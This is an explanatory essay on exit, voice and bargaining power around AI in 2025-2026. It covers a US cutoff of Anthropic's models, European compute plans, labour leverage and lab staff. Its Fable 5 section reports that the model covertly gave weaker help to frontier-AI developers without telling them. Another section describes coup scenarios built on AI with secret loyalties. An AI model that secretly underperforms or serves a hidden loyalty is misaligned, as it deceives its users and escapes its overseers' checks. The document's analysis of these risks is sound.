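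Threats of this kind also weaken with use. As Woodward and Rogoyski put it, "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." For years the United States deliberately blurred the civilian signal of its GPS satellite navigation system. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe's system, Galileo, didn't offer its first services until 2016. The delay did little harm, because finding a position on a map is no harder than it was in 2000. But if Europe took 14 years to build an AI model that matched today's best, the model would be outdated and useless to a bank long before it was finished.

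### European plans and reluctant buyers

Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the cut-off a wake-up call, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The fullest early response was *Dependence Day* (2026), a note the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order. It places the order in a series with earlier cases. In 2019 the software company Adobe moved to close Venezuelan customers' accounts because of American sanctions. In 2025 Washington sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who can no longer use American digital services.

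The French AI and Digital Council wants public bodies to favour European suppliers, large industrial companies to buy from them, and time reserved on Europe's publicly funded supercomputers for a shared effort to build frontier models. It also hopes to recruit foreign researchers from American laboratories, since the order had just barred some of them from using their own company's models. The council warns that putting an American company's servers in France might help in negotiations but would not prevent a cut-off, because the company would still have to obey an American order.

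The European Union's main response to this dependence is to build its own AI capacity. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, mostly for AI in general, and originally included four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI processors each. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). Seven centres of that size would hold 700,000 processors in total, while Woodward and Rogoyski give a figure of 550,000 for a single American site, Colossus 2. The European centres would also rely on imported processors.

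European firms also have to want what the centres produce. Suppose an American system is worth 100 a month to a German manufacturer and a European one 85. The firm would give up 15 a month, or 180 a year, by choosing the European system. If it stays with the American system and loses access, it might have no system for two months while it installs the European one, a loss of 170 compared with having used the European system all along. Buying the European system would make sense only if the firm expected more than one cut-off a year.

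Buying foreign AI is a reasonable decision for a single German firm, but it is bad for Germany if every firm does it. European suppliers would have few customers and little money for chips, and if foreign access were cut off, they would be too small to serve the whole country. The best argument for governments buying European AI even when it costs more is that they would be paying for spare capacity that no single firm has reason to pay for.

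Firms may also overestimate what they would give up. Hua found no clear loss of output among programmers who fell back on a weaker model, and the French council doubts that the most advanced models yet bring large gains in productivity. Security is an exception. In Europe 2031, a scenario that Michiel Bakker and co-authors published in June 2026, France and Germany propose to require European AI in critical public services. A wave of ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, then hits the organisations that had switched early, because their defences were behind the frontier. The scenario is not evidence, but it shows why a "buy European" rule would be most dangerous for security work.

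Other proposals would make access to American AI more dependable. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests that the EU use its large market to obtain commitments on supply before a crisis. The Europe 2031 scenario proposes letting American companies build data centres in Europe in return for guaranteed access, which Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* presents as one of the scenario's uncomfortable compromises. The French council's warning applies to the models in those centres, but the chips would be in Europe, and a European government might be able to use them to run an open-weight model after a cut-off.

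A country could also try to become a trusted partner, like the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 early, but Washington could attach conditions to that status or take it away. The United Arab Emirates obtained American chips and a plan for a vast data-centre campus partly by accepting limits on its cooperation with China. A country that agrees to such limits gets better access now but leaves itself with a worse alternative later, so the United States could ask for more the next time.

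### Who could build, pool, stockpile or bargain

A country's options depend largely on compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5 per cent, and the scenario gives the United States 80 per cent. The Future Society's *European AI Compute* puts the EU at 5 per cent, the United States at 75 and China at 15. China's share is especially uncertain. It is about 11 per cent measured by the electricity its data centres can draw, but about 5 per cent measured by what their chips can do, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

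Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have about 21 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2031, ten times as much as at the end of 2026. The world would then have about 373 gigawatts, so Europe's share would still be between 5 and 6 per cent. Reaching 15 per cent, the scenario's more ambitious target, would take 56 gigawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, so the extra 35 gigawatts would cost about $1.4 trillion. The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed reaching 15 per cent by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

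| Strategy | Who could attempt it | What it would secure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier model | United States, China | The newest abilities | Both need chips or machines from abroad |
| Build a model one or two years behind | France, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states | Work with a fixed standard | Sellers of chips refuse an export licence |
| Pool compute with other countries | The EU or a smaller coalition | A smaller lag | Partners disagree or leave |
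| Stockpile open weights and chips | Almost any government | Essential public services for some years | The models fall behind and the chips wear out |
| Bargain | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the EU as a market | Continued access to the newest models | Retaliation, or a broken promise |

Building their own AI models is easier for countries that can wait. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today should cost about $125 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. A middle-sized country could afford that, but it would probably still train the model on American-designed chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 per cent had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American, which suggests that more than half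 of the world's "sovereign" AI projects involve an American company.

Pooling would help most with training. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) examines *distributed training*, in which data centres in different places work on the same model, and recommends common rules for permits, grid connections and moving data within the EU. Five gigafactories working together would have nearly as many processors as Colossus 2, although they would lose some time exchanging results. Getting countries to agree could be harder than the engineering. When the United States invited allies to join Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, France at first opposed EU membership, and the EU joined only in late June. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites this as a sign of Europe's fragmentation, and notes that Japan and South Korea had joined earlier despite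 their growing distrust of the United States.

Stockpiling is the cheapest strategy and the only one open to poor countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run open-weight models for its own essential services at a cost of tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They advise governments to keep copies of the weights and the machines to run them, rather than assume that download sites will always be available. The US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July, and its allies might be pressured to do the same.

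Bargaining suits countries that make something the AI industry cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the Europe 2031 scenario, Washington moves to seize the company in 2031. A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Europe 2031*, argues that ASML should be Europe's strongest bargaining asset and looks like a liability only because the scenario treats AI as a race with a single ranking.

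The Netherlands could respond to a US cutoff of AI models by halting exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, but the two threats work at very different speeds. Dutch users would lose a model within hours of the United States switching it off. After a Dutch export ban, American data centres would keep running on the chips they have, and the shortage would appear months or years later. Hirschman's theory predicts that the side able to endure the interruption longer will get its way. ASML therefore gives the Netherlands good leverage in a long dispute but little in a crisis, unless the country also has a stockpile that lets it wait.

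### When the Pentagon wanted to leave

States are also customers of AI companies, and in 2026 the most powerful state, the United States, left its supplier, Anthropic. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, says that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory allowed to run its models on classified American government networks. The Pentagon accepted restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 it asked to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused.

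On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks, so the Pentagon had another supplier. Switching still took time because a replacement had to run on secure computers, and staff had to reconnect and retest the software that relied on Claude. The president gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

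In terms of the exit game, the Pentagon had a good alternative, but Anthropic did not need its business. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's sales were then running at about $14 billion a year, so losing the whole amount in one year would have cost it less than 1.5 per cent of its revenue. The supply-chain label was a far greater threat, because Hegseth said that companies working for the military could no longer do business with Anthropic, which could have included the cloud companies that supply its compute. Unlike an ordinary customer, who has no further hold over a supplier after leaving, a government can press others to leave as well.

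In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* also describes this ruling. An appeals court in Washington, however, declined in April to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a separate law. Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in June, when Rozenshtein called it "legally dubious" and thought the export order had a stronger legal basis.

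Some officials connected the two disputes. Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Whether or not the Pentagon dispute influenced the Commerce Department, the same government had been Anthropic's customer, had tried to scare off its other customers, and then decided which of them Anthropic could serve.

The dispute also shows a drawback of having several suppliers. Because OpenAI was available, no single company could decide what the American military did with AI, which many people would think right in a democracy. But having an alternative also made Anthropic's refusal a weaker restraint on the state. If a government wanted AI for surveillance that most laboratories thought wrong, it would need only one willing laboratory.

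### Whether national AI moves the power to governments at home

A national AI programme might protect a country from the American government but leave its citizens more exposed to their own. The ministry that pays for the data centres could decide who uses them, read what people send, and cut off a newspaper or an opposition party. Citizens can cancel a subscription to a foreign AI service more easily than they can leave their country. The French AI and Digital Council, which favours more European autonomy, says the American government's idea of digital sovereignty has come to resemble China's, in which the state asserts control.

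Events in 2026 support part of this worry. The order of 12 June took Fable 5 away from Americans too, and the government used its purchasing power and legal authority against an American company. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues for examining how such restrictions affect democracy as well as security. Similar actions could happen more easily in a country with weak courts and a single state-owned AI company than in the United States, which has independent courts and several rich laboratories.

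Still, it matters whether the government that controls a country's AI is its own or a foreign one. French voters can remove a French government that abuses its control of AI, and French courts can overrule it. They can't vote in US elections, and French firms had no say in the terms on which Fable 5 came back. In Hirschman's terms, a national programme can give people more voice even where it doesn't make exit easier. That voice is worth a lot in France but very little in a dictatorship, where voters and courts can't check the government.

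Whether a national AI programme makes exit easier depends on whether it preserves the alternatives people already have. If France pays for a second-best model and lets everyone keep using Claude and Gemini, its citizens gain an option that no foreign government can remove. If it also publishes the weights, they can keep using the model even if their own government wants them to stop. But if it requires French firms to use the national model, or bans foreign ones, it removes the competition that would have constrained the new supplier. Saudi Arabia has entrusted its plans to one state-backed company, HUMAIN, while the EU intends to spread its gigafactories among several groups of companies. Both would still buy their chips abroad, but European users would be less dependent on one national supplier.

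## Workers and the power to withhold labour

French citizens have leverage over their government beyond their votes, because it needs people to pay taxes and staff its ministries. Employers need people too, and they can't easily underpay a worker who can quit for a decent job elsewhere. AI could weaken both kinds of leverage by doing the work that governments and employers now need people for.

### How the option to quit sets wages

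Employers can pay less than their rivals without losing all their staff, because workers know of only some vacancies, need time to move and like some jobs better than others. Economists call this *monopsony power*, and a firm can have it even in a city full of other employers. A firm would have none if every worker could move at once to an identical job, because it would lose its whole staff if it paid a penny less than its rivals. Economists measure monopsony power by e, the percentage by which a firm's workforce changes when that firm alone changes its pay by 1 per cent. If e is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10 per cent loses about 20 per cent of its staff.

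Suppose such a firm has 100 workers on $20 an hour and wants one more. It has to raise pay by half a per cent, or 10 cents, to attract 1 per cent more staff. If it pays everyone the same, the new worker costs about $20 in wages plus $10 in rises for the other 100. The firm will therefore hire only if the newcomer adds at least $30 an hour. In general, the cost of one more worker is w(1 + 1/e), where w is the wage. The firm hires until that cost equals m, the value the last worker adds, so

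w = m × e / (1 + e)

With e = 4 the worker gets 80 per cent of that value, and with e = 2 about 67 per cent. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, review attempts to measure e and find that most estimates lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. Individual results vary a great deal:

| Workers studied | e | Wage the formula implies, as a share of m |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses at American veterans' hospitals | 0.1 | 9% |
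| Recruits to a Mexican government programme | 2.15 | 68% |
| Workers at construction firms bidding for public contracts | about 4 | 80% |
| Staff of a large private employer in London | 4.6 | 82% |
| American warehouse workers after the pandemic | about 17 | 94% |

The formula implies that the nurses earned 9 per cent of what they were worth, which is implausible. Caldwell and colleagues warn against inferring wages directly from e, because minimum wages, ideas of fairness and the need to keep staff working hard also affect pay. The formula is better at predicting whether pay will rise or fall when workers gain or lose alternatives.

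In experiments with Uber, drivers who could also drive for its rival Lyft responded more strongly to changes in pay than those who could not, which suggests that alternatives matter. Workers also respond more strongly over time. One study cited by Caldwell and colleagues put e between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run. The formula gives a wage of 60 per cent when e is 1.5 and 83 per cent when e is 5, so an employer that looks only a few months ahead has much more power over its staff than one that has to keep them for years.

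### How AI could change what workers can ask for

AI could make people more productive and easier to underpay at the same time. Suppose an accounts clerk's work is worth $30 an hour and e is 4, so the clerk earns $24. AI then raises the value of the work to $36, but other firms stop hiring clerks and e falls to 2. The clerk now gets two-thirds of $36, which is still $24, and the employer keeps the whole $6 gain.

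Clerks dismissed by other firms would also be looking for work, which would push wages down further. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how this can slow automation, because lower wages reduce what a firm saves by replacing workers. This is poor protection for workers, since those who keep their jobs might then earn little more than the cost of the AI that could replace them.

Workers would also have fewer alternatives if a few firms used AI so well that their competitors closed. The effect of one company dominating the supply of AI itself is less clear. A monopolist charges more for AI and sells less of it, so other firms replace fewer people. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models such a monopoly and finds that, compared with competition, it lowers total output and the pay of workers whose skills complement AI, but raises the pay of workers whom AI can replace. Competition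 among AI laboratories protects their customers, but it could weaken the bargaining position of some of those customers' staff.

AI could also create new employers. If it handled the bookkeeping, contracts and marketing, two clerks might be able to open their own practice, and a small shop might be able to afford its first employee. Clerks who stayed in their jobs would benefit too, because their employer would know they could leave. But the owners of a two-person practice that runs on AI would depend on their AI provider's terms instead of an employer's.

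*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses a simulation to show how hard the overall effect is to guess. AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, and firms hire whichever suits them. Unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points when AI cost 70 per cent of a human wage, but by 9.2 points when AI cost the same as a person, because firms then had no savings to expand with. In the second case no firm dismissed anyone, and people lost out only by not getting jobs they would otherwise have got.

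### Hiring, pay and labour's share in 2025 and 2026

American payroll records show a similar pattern among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, track between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier.

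Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers find no sign of widespread job losses. Fortune (2026), using a dashboard built from the payroll data, reports that employment in the most exposed occupations fell by only 0.2 per cent in the year to April 2026, while employment in the least exposed grew by 0.1 per cent.

Young workers lost ground mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The drop in hiring weakens exit more than the number suggests, because it also affects workers who still have jobs. A 24-year-old programmer may earn the same salary as before, but threatening to leave gives them less bargaining power when fewer firms are recruiting. If this continues, the wage formula predicts that pay will eventually suffer too.

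AI probably caused part of this, but how much is uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than ADP's records do. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Where people mostly use it to help with their work, employment is flat or rising.

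It probably explains much less of the fall in labour's share of income. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers received 52.8 per cent of what nonfarm businesses produced in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent while hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent after inflation.

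US workers' share of national income was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Most of the 11-point fall therefore came before anyone was using generative AI at work. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, says the decline began in 2001 (EconoTimes 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). The economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent gains in productivity also predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

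Labour's share is also a poor measure of leverage. If output grows from 100 to 120 and total pay grows from 60 to 66, workers' share falls from 60 to 55 per cent even though they are better paid. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same pattern for AI under its baseline assumptions. Some workers have far more leverage than their pay implies. Air traffic controllers' pay is tiny compared with airlines' revenue, but no flights leave if they all stay at home.

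### Why the powerful have had to bargain

States have needed people even more than firms have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historian Charles Tilly's argument that rulers became more responsive because they relied on their subjects for work, taxes and military service. A state had reason to build schools if it wanted a skilled workforce, and to extend political rights if it wanted a motivated army.

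Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence has done more than votes and boycotts to keep states and economies useful to people. AI could end it without anyone planning to. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that let AI make them, and a country that relied on human soldiers would worry about one that did not. Unions would lose leverage because employers could use AI instead of their members. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to care whether citizens prospered. In this scenario, people may lose influence to AI systems themselves, so that even the companies' owners no longer control the economy's direction.

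*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI gives states and companies an income that does not depend on ordinary people, as oil does for some governments. The winners in this account are humans rather than AI systems. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring juniors first, then to dismiss staff from the bottom up. The payroll records fit the first step, though firms could stop there.

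They also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies to tell whether the process has begun. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those, the government would need its other taxpayers much less.

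Oil money does not always lead to misery. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head and autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists who made the comparison think that rulers spend on welfare when they see a threat to their survival. If so, AI that made revolt hopeless would remove the reason for Oman's welfare spending.

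*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a much faster way to lose this power. A small group that wants to seize a state has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. An army of AI systems that obeyed one leader would not refuse such an order.

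Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties built into them, and exclusive access by a few people to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. None of these requires AI to replace most workers. A plotter needs to automate only the jobs of people who could stop the plot, so citizens could lose the protection that withholding labour gives them while nearly all of them still had jobs.

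### Whether people would really lose their leverage

Rulers who needed labour have often forced people to supply it, as slave owners did. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, surviving peasants in much of western Europe won better terms because they could leave for lords who were short of workers. But over the following centuries, many lords in eastern Europe responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. Being needed gives people power only if they can also leave or refuse, so AI would bring the greatest change in free countries, where people now have the most to lose.

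Elections are a better reason for hope. Pensioners mostly do not work and cannot strike, but few democratic governments dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, as politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and the state needed less cooperation to carry them out. That seems possible, but it would take time, which voters could use to protect themselves. Voters would find it harder to remove the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe, since a government that loses an election leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed.

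Income from ownership could replace wages. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and a country that held a similar stake in AI companies could pay everyone a dividend. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay prosperous this way while losing control over what the economy produces. Shareholders have less power to withhold than workers do, because a firm loses a worker's labour when the worker quits but keeps a shareholder's capital when the shares are sold to someone else. Shareholders have more influence through voting than through threatening to sell, but most people own too few shares for their votes to count unless a public fund casts them together.

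Some work may also continue to need people. If AI does nine-tenths of a job and only a person can do the rest, that person can stop production by refusing to work, and pay could rise a great deal. How much it rises depends on how many people can do the remaining tenth. If a country needs 10,000 people to inspect what AI has built and 5 million are able to do it, the inspectors are easy to replace and have little leverage. Drago and Laine argue that parents may well want human teachers, but a state with no use for educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. This would be true in an autocracy such as Equatorial Guinea, but in a democracy parents would vote to fund schools anyway.

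*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption is questionable because building AI takes electricians, planning permission and political goodwill, and people who are losing their jobs can withhold all three while they still have them. However, the people best placed to interrupt AI development work for the laboratories.

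### The staff of AI laboratories

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job and said it would hire them too. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who remained after his dismissal left the board.

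The OpenAI staff's threat to quit was unusually credible. They had jobs waiting at a company with plenty of chips, California law left them free to take those jobs, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without its researchers. They also stood to lose money, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

But the staff used their power to restore Altman, the chief executive the board had tried to remove. The board was the formal check on him, and it could not control the company once the employees took his side. Anyone counting on laboratory staff to restrain a dangerous leader should therefore consider whom the staff are likely to support. Employees whose savings consist of company shares have a reason to back whoever they think will make those shares valuable.

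Employees who leave can also lose the right to speak freely about their employer. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Hundreds of employees had left more quietly without changing the terms, but after Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares.

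The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and outside experts. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter backing Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use, but OpenAI still took the Pentagon's contract.

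Departures can weaken the pressure on a laboratory, just as the Nigerian railway faced less pressure after its angriest shippers left. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded his team, and employees who shared his concerns but stayed had one fewer senior ally.

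Staff who leave an AI company can create alternatives for everyone else. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, which gave ChatGPT customers the option of switching to Claude. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which later published the open-weight model Inkling.

### Rules on leaving and speaking out

Those founders benefited from working in California, which has refused to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements since 1872. These agreements stop people from working for a competitor for some time after they leave a job. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have banned most of them across the United States, but a court in Texas set it aside that August, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

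British courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes to keep some of its British staff from joining rival laboratories for up to a year, while paying them in full. AI research moves fast enough that competitors may already have a researcher's knowledge by the end of that year. Full pay makes the wait easier for the researcher but doesn't help a start-up that needs to hire immediately.

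Whistleblower laws protect workers who speak out, either while employed or after leaving. Most American ones cover reports that an employer has broken the law, which is little help when no law yet forbids the danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by protecting certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

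SB 53's protection for whistleblowers has two gaps. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovered something alarming might have to rely on older laws. The law also defines catastrophe mainly as a single incident that kills or injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an executive had a model trained to be secretly loyal to him, he might be preparing something worse, but an employee who reported it could have trouble showing that it met the definition.

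### When AI does more of the research

Researchers' leverage was still growing in the middle of 2025, when Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. AI could increase it further for a while. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and AI does 80 per cent of the work, but only people can do the other 20 per cent, which includes choosing experiments and judging the results. If half the researchers leave, the laboratory can complete only about half as many projects, however many AI systems it runs. Each departure then stops five times as much work as it would if researchers did everything without AI.

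If AI can do the remaining 20 per cent tolerably well, the laboratory would lose at most a tenth of its work in the same walkout, and could replace that by renting more chips. The staff would have no more leverage than a citizen whom the government no longer needs. They could lose their leverage abruptly, because the change depends on AI becoming good enough at the last few tasks. Researchers who want binding rights, such as a protected channel to an independent board, should demand them before that happens.

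Staff are also a safeguard because they can report what they see. A plan that needs 300 engineers is harder to keep secret than one that needs three people and a great deal of compute. Stronger whistleblower laws would not help much if almost nobody knew enough to report anything.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want laboratories to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to check models for secret loyalties. A model trained this way would refuse as the Soviet unit did in 1991, but it could not resign, and whoever controls its training could remove the refusal. The outside experts would need access to the models that laboratories use internally, since a plotter would use those.

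## Whether departures and protest change what AI companies do

Customers can put pressure on a company by withholding money, much as staff can by withholding work. In four well-known disputes in 2025 and 2026, customers of OpenAI and Anthropic protested, left or threatened to leave, and the companies conceded some points, sometimes within days. The companies also faced other pressures each time, so it is hard to say how much the customers achieved on their own.

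### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and took its predecessor, GPT-4o, away from most users. Thousands of people complained online within hours, many of them under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days Altman acknowledged the complaints, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August, from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and labelled it by topic. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Lai also searched the posts for language about losing a choice. Posts with such language were nearly twice as likely as the rest to make claims about users' rights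 (28 per cent against 15). Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the figure was 52 per cent.

Few of the posts discussed moving to another chatbot. Lai argues that users protested instead because leaving seemed impossible. ChatGPT was central to many people's work and study, and those who saw GPT-4o as a companion did not believe it could exist anywhere else. One wrote of a chatbot character, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

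That explanation fits the people who posted, but it may not fit ChatGPT's users in general, because anyone who had already moved to Claude or Gemini had little reason to post under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o. The protesters were free to leave ChatGPT, but they could not take GPT-4o with them because OpenAI had never published its weights.

Restoring GPT-4o to ChatGPT in August cost OpenAI little because the company was still running the model for API customers. Also, on GPT-5's first day, a fault in the software that chose between its versions made it seem less capable than it was, so some of the people demanding GPT-4o may have wanted a model that worked properly rather than GPT-4o in particular.

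The campaign kept GPT-4o available for only about six months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign through 61,846 posts up to March 2026, using GPT-4o mini to classify them. The complaints spread from access to how OpenAI managed the model. In September 2025, for example, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during an emotional conversation, whichever one the user had picked. On 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. People protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

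OpenAI said by then that only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates demand for the model, because most users were on free plans and could not choose it. The company also had a safety argument, since it said GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. Both outcomes fit Schoppa's view that protest works partly by giving rulers information they lack. In August OpenAI seems to have been surprised by how much people cared. By February it had six months of usage figures and could judge how many customers it stood to lose.

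### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. One paragraph disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help to people developing frontier models, without telling them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage, which covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. These safeguards could rewrite the user's request or adjust the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

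Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's, which would widen its lead.

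The next day Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. According to Bu's summary on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the Wall Street Journal reported in July that Fable 5 still refused requests that Anthropic's filters flagged. A spokesperson said the limits were there to stop foreign adversaries from creating serious security risks. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the disclosure but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals.

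Disclosure still matters for exit because a researcher who sees Fable 5 refuse a question can take it to GPT or an open-weight model. If Fable 5 holds back without the researcher knowing, they may blame the poor answer on the question.

But customers were unlikely to get the limits removed by threatening to leave. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and the limits were meant to enforce that rule. If a rival laboratory stopped using Fable 5 to build its training systems, it would be doing what Anthropic wanted. In that case L, which is what the powerful party in the exit game gains by keeping someone, is negative. This is a serious gap in exit's protection, because a dominant laboratory that wanted to stay dominant would restrict this kind of work first.

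### The 30-day rule

Fable 5 also came with a rule that Anthropic would keep business customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Many banks, hospitals and law firms had relied on *zero data retention*, under which the provider keeps neither after processing a request. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that skilled attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a filter that checks each request separately and then discards it will miss them.

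Microsoft stopped letting its own employees choose Fable 5 in its programming assistant but kept selling the model to customers, according to TelecomLive's *Microsoft is not the only company ‘warning’ about using Anthropic Claude Fable*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent testers refused to submit their private test questions. By July, start-up founders and software executives were telling the Wall Street Journal that they had switched to cheaper models.

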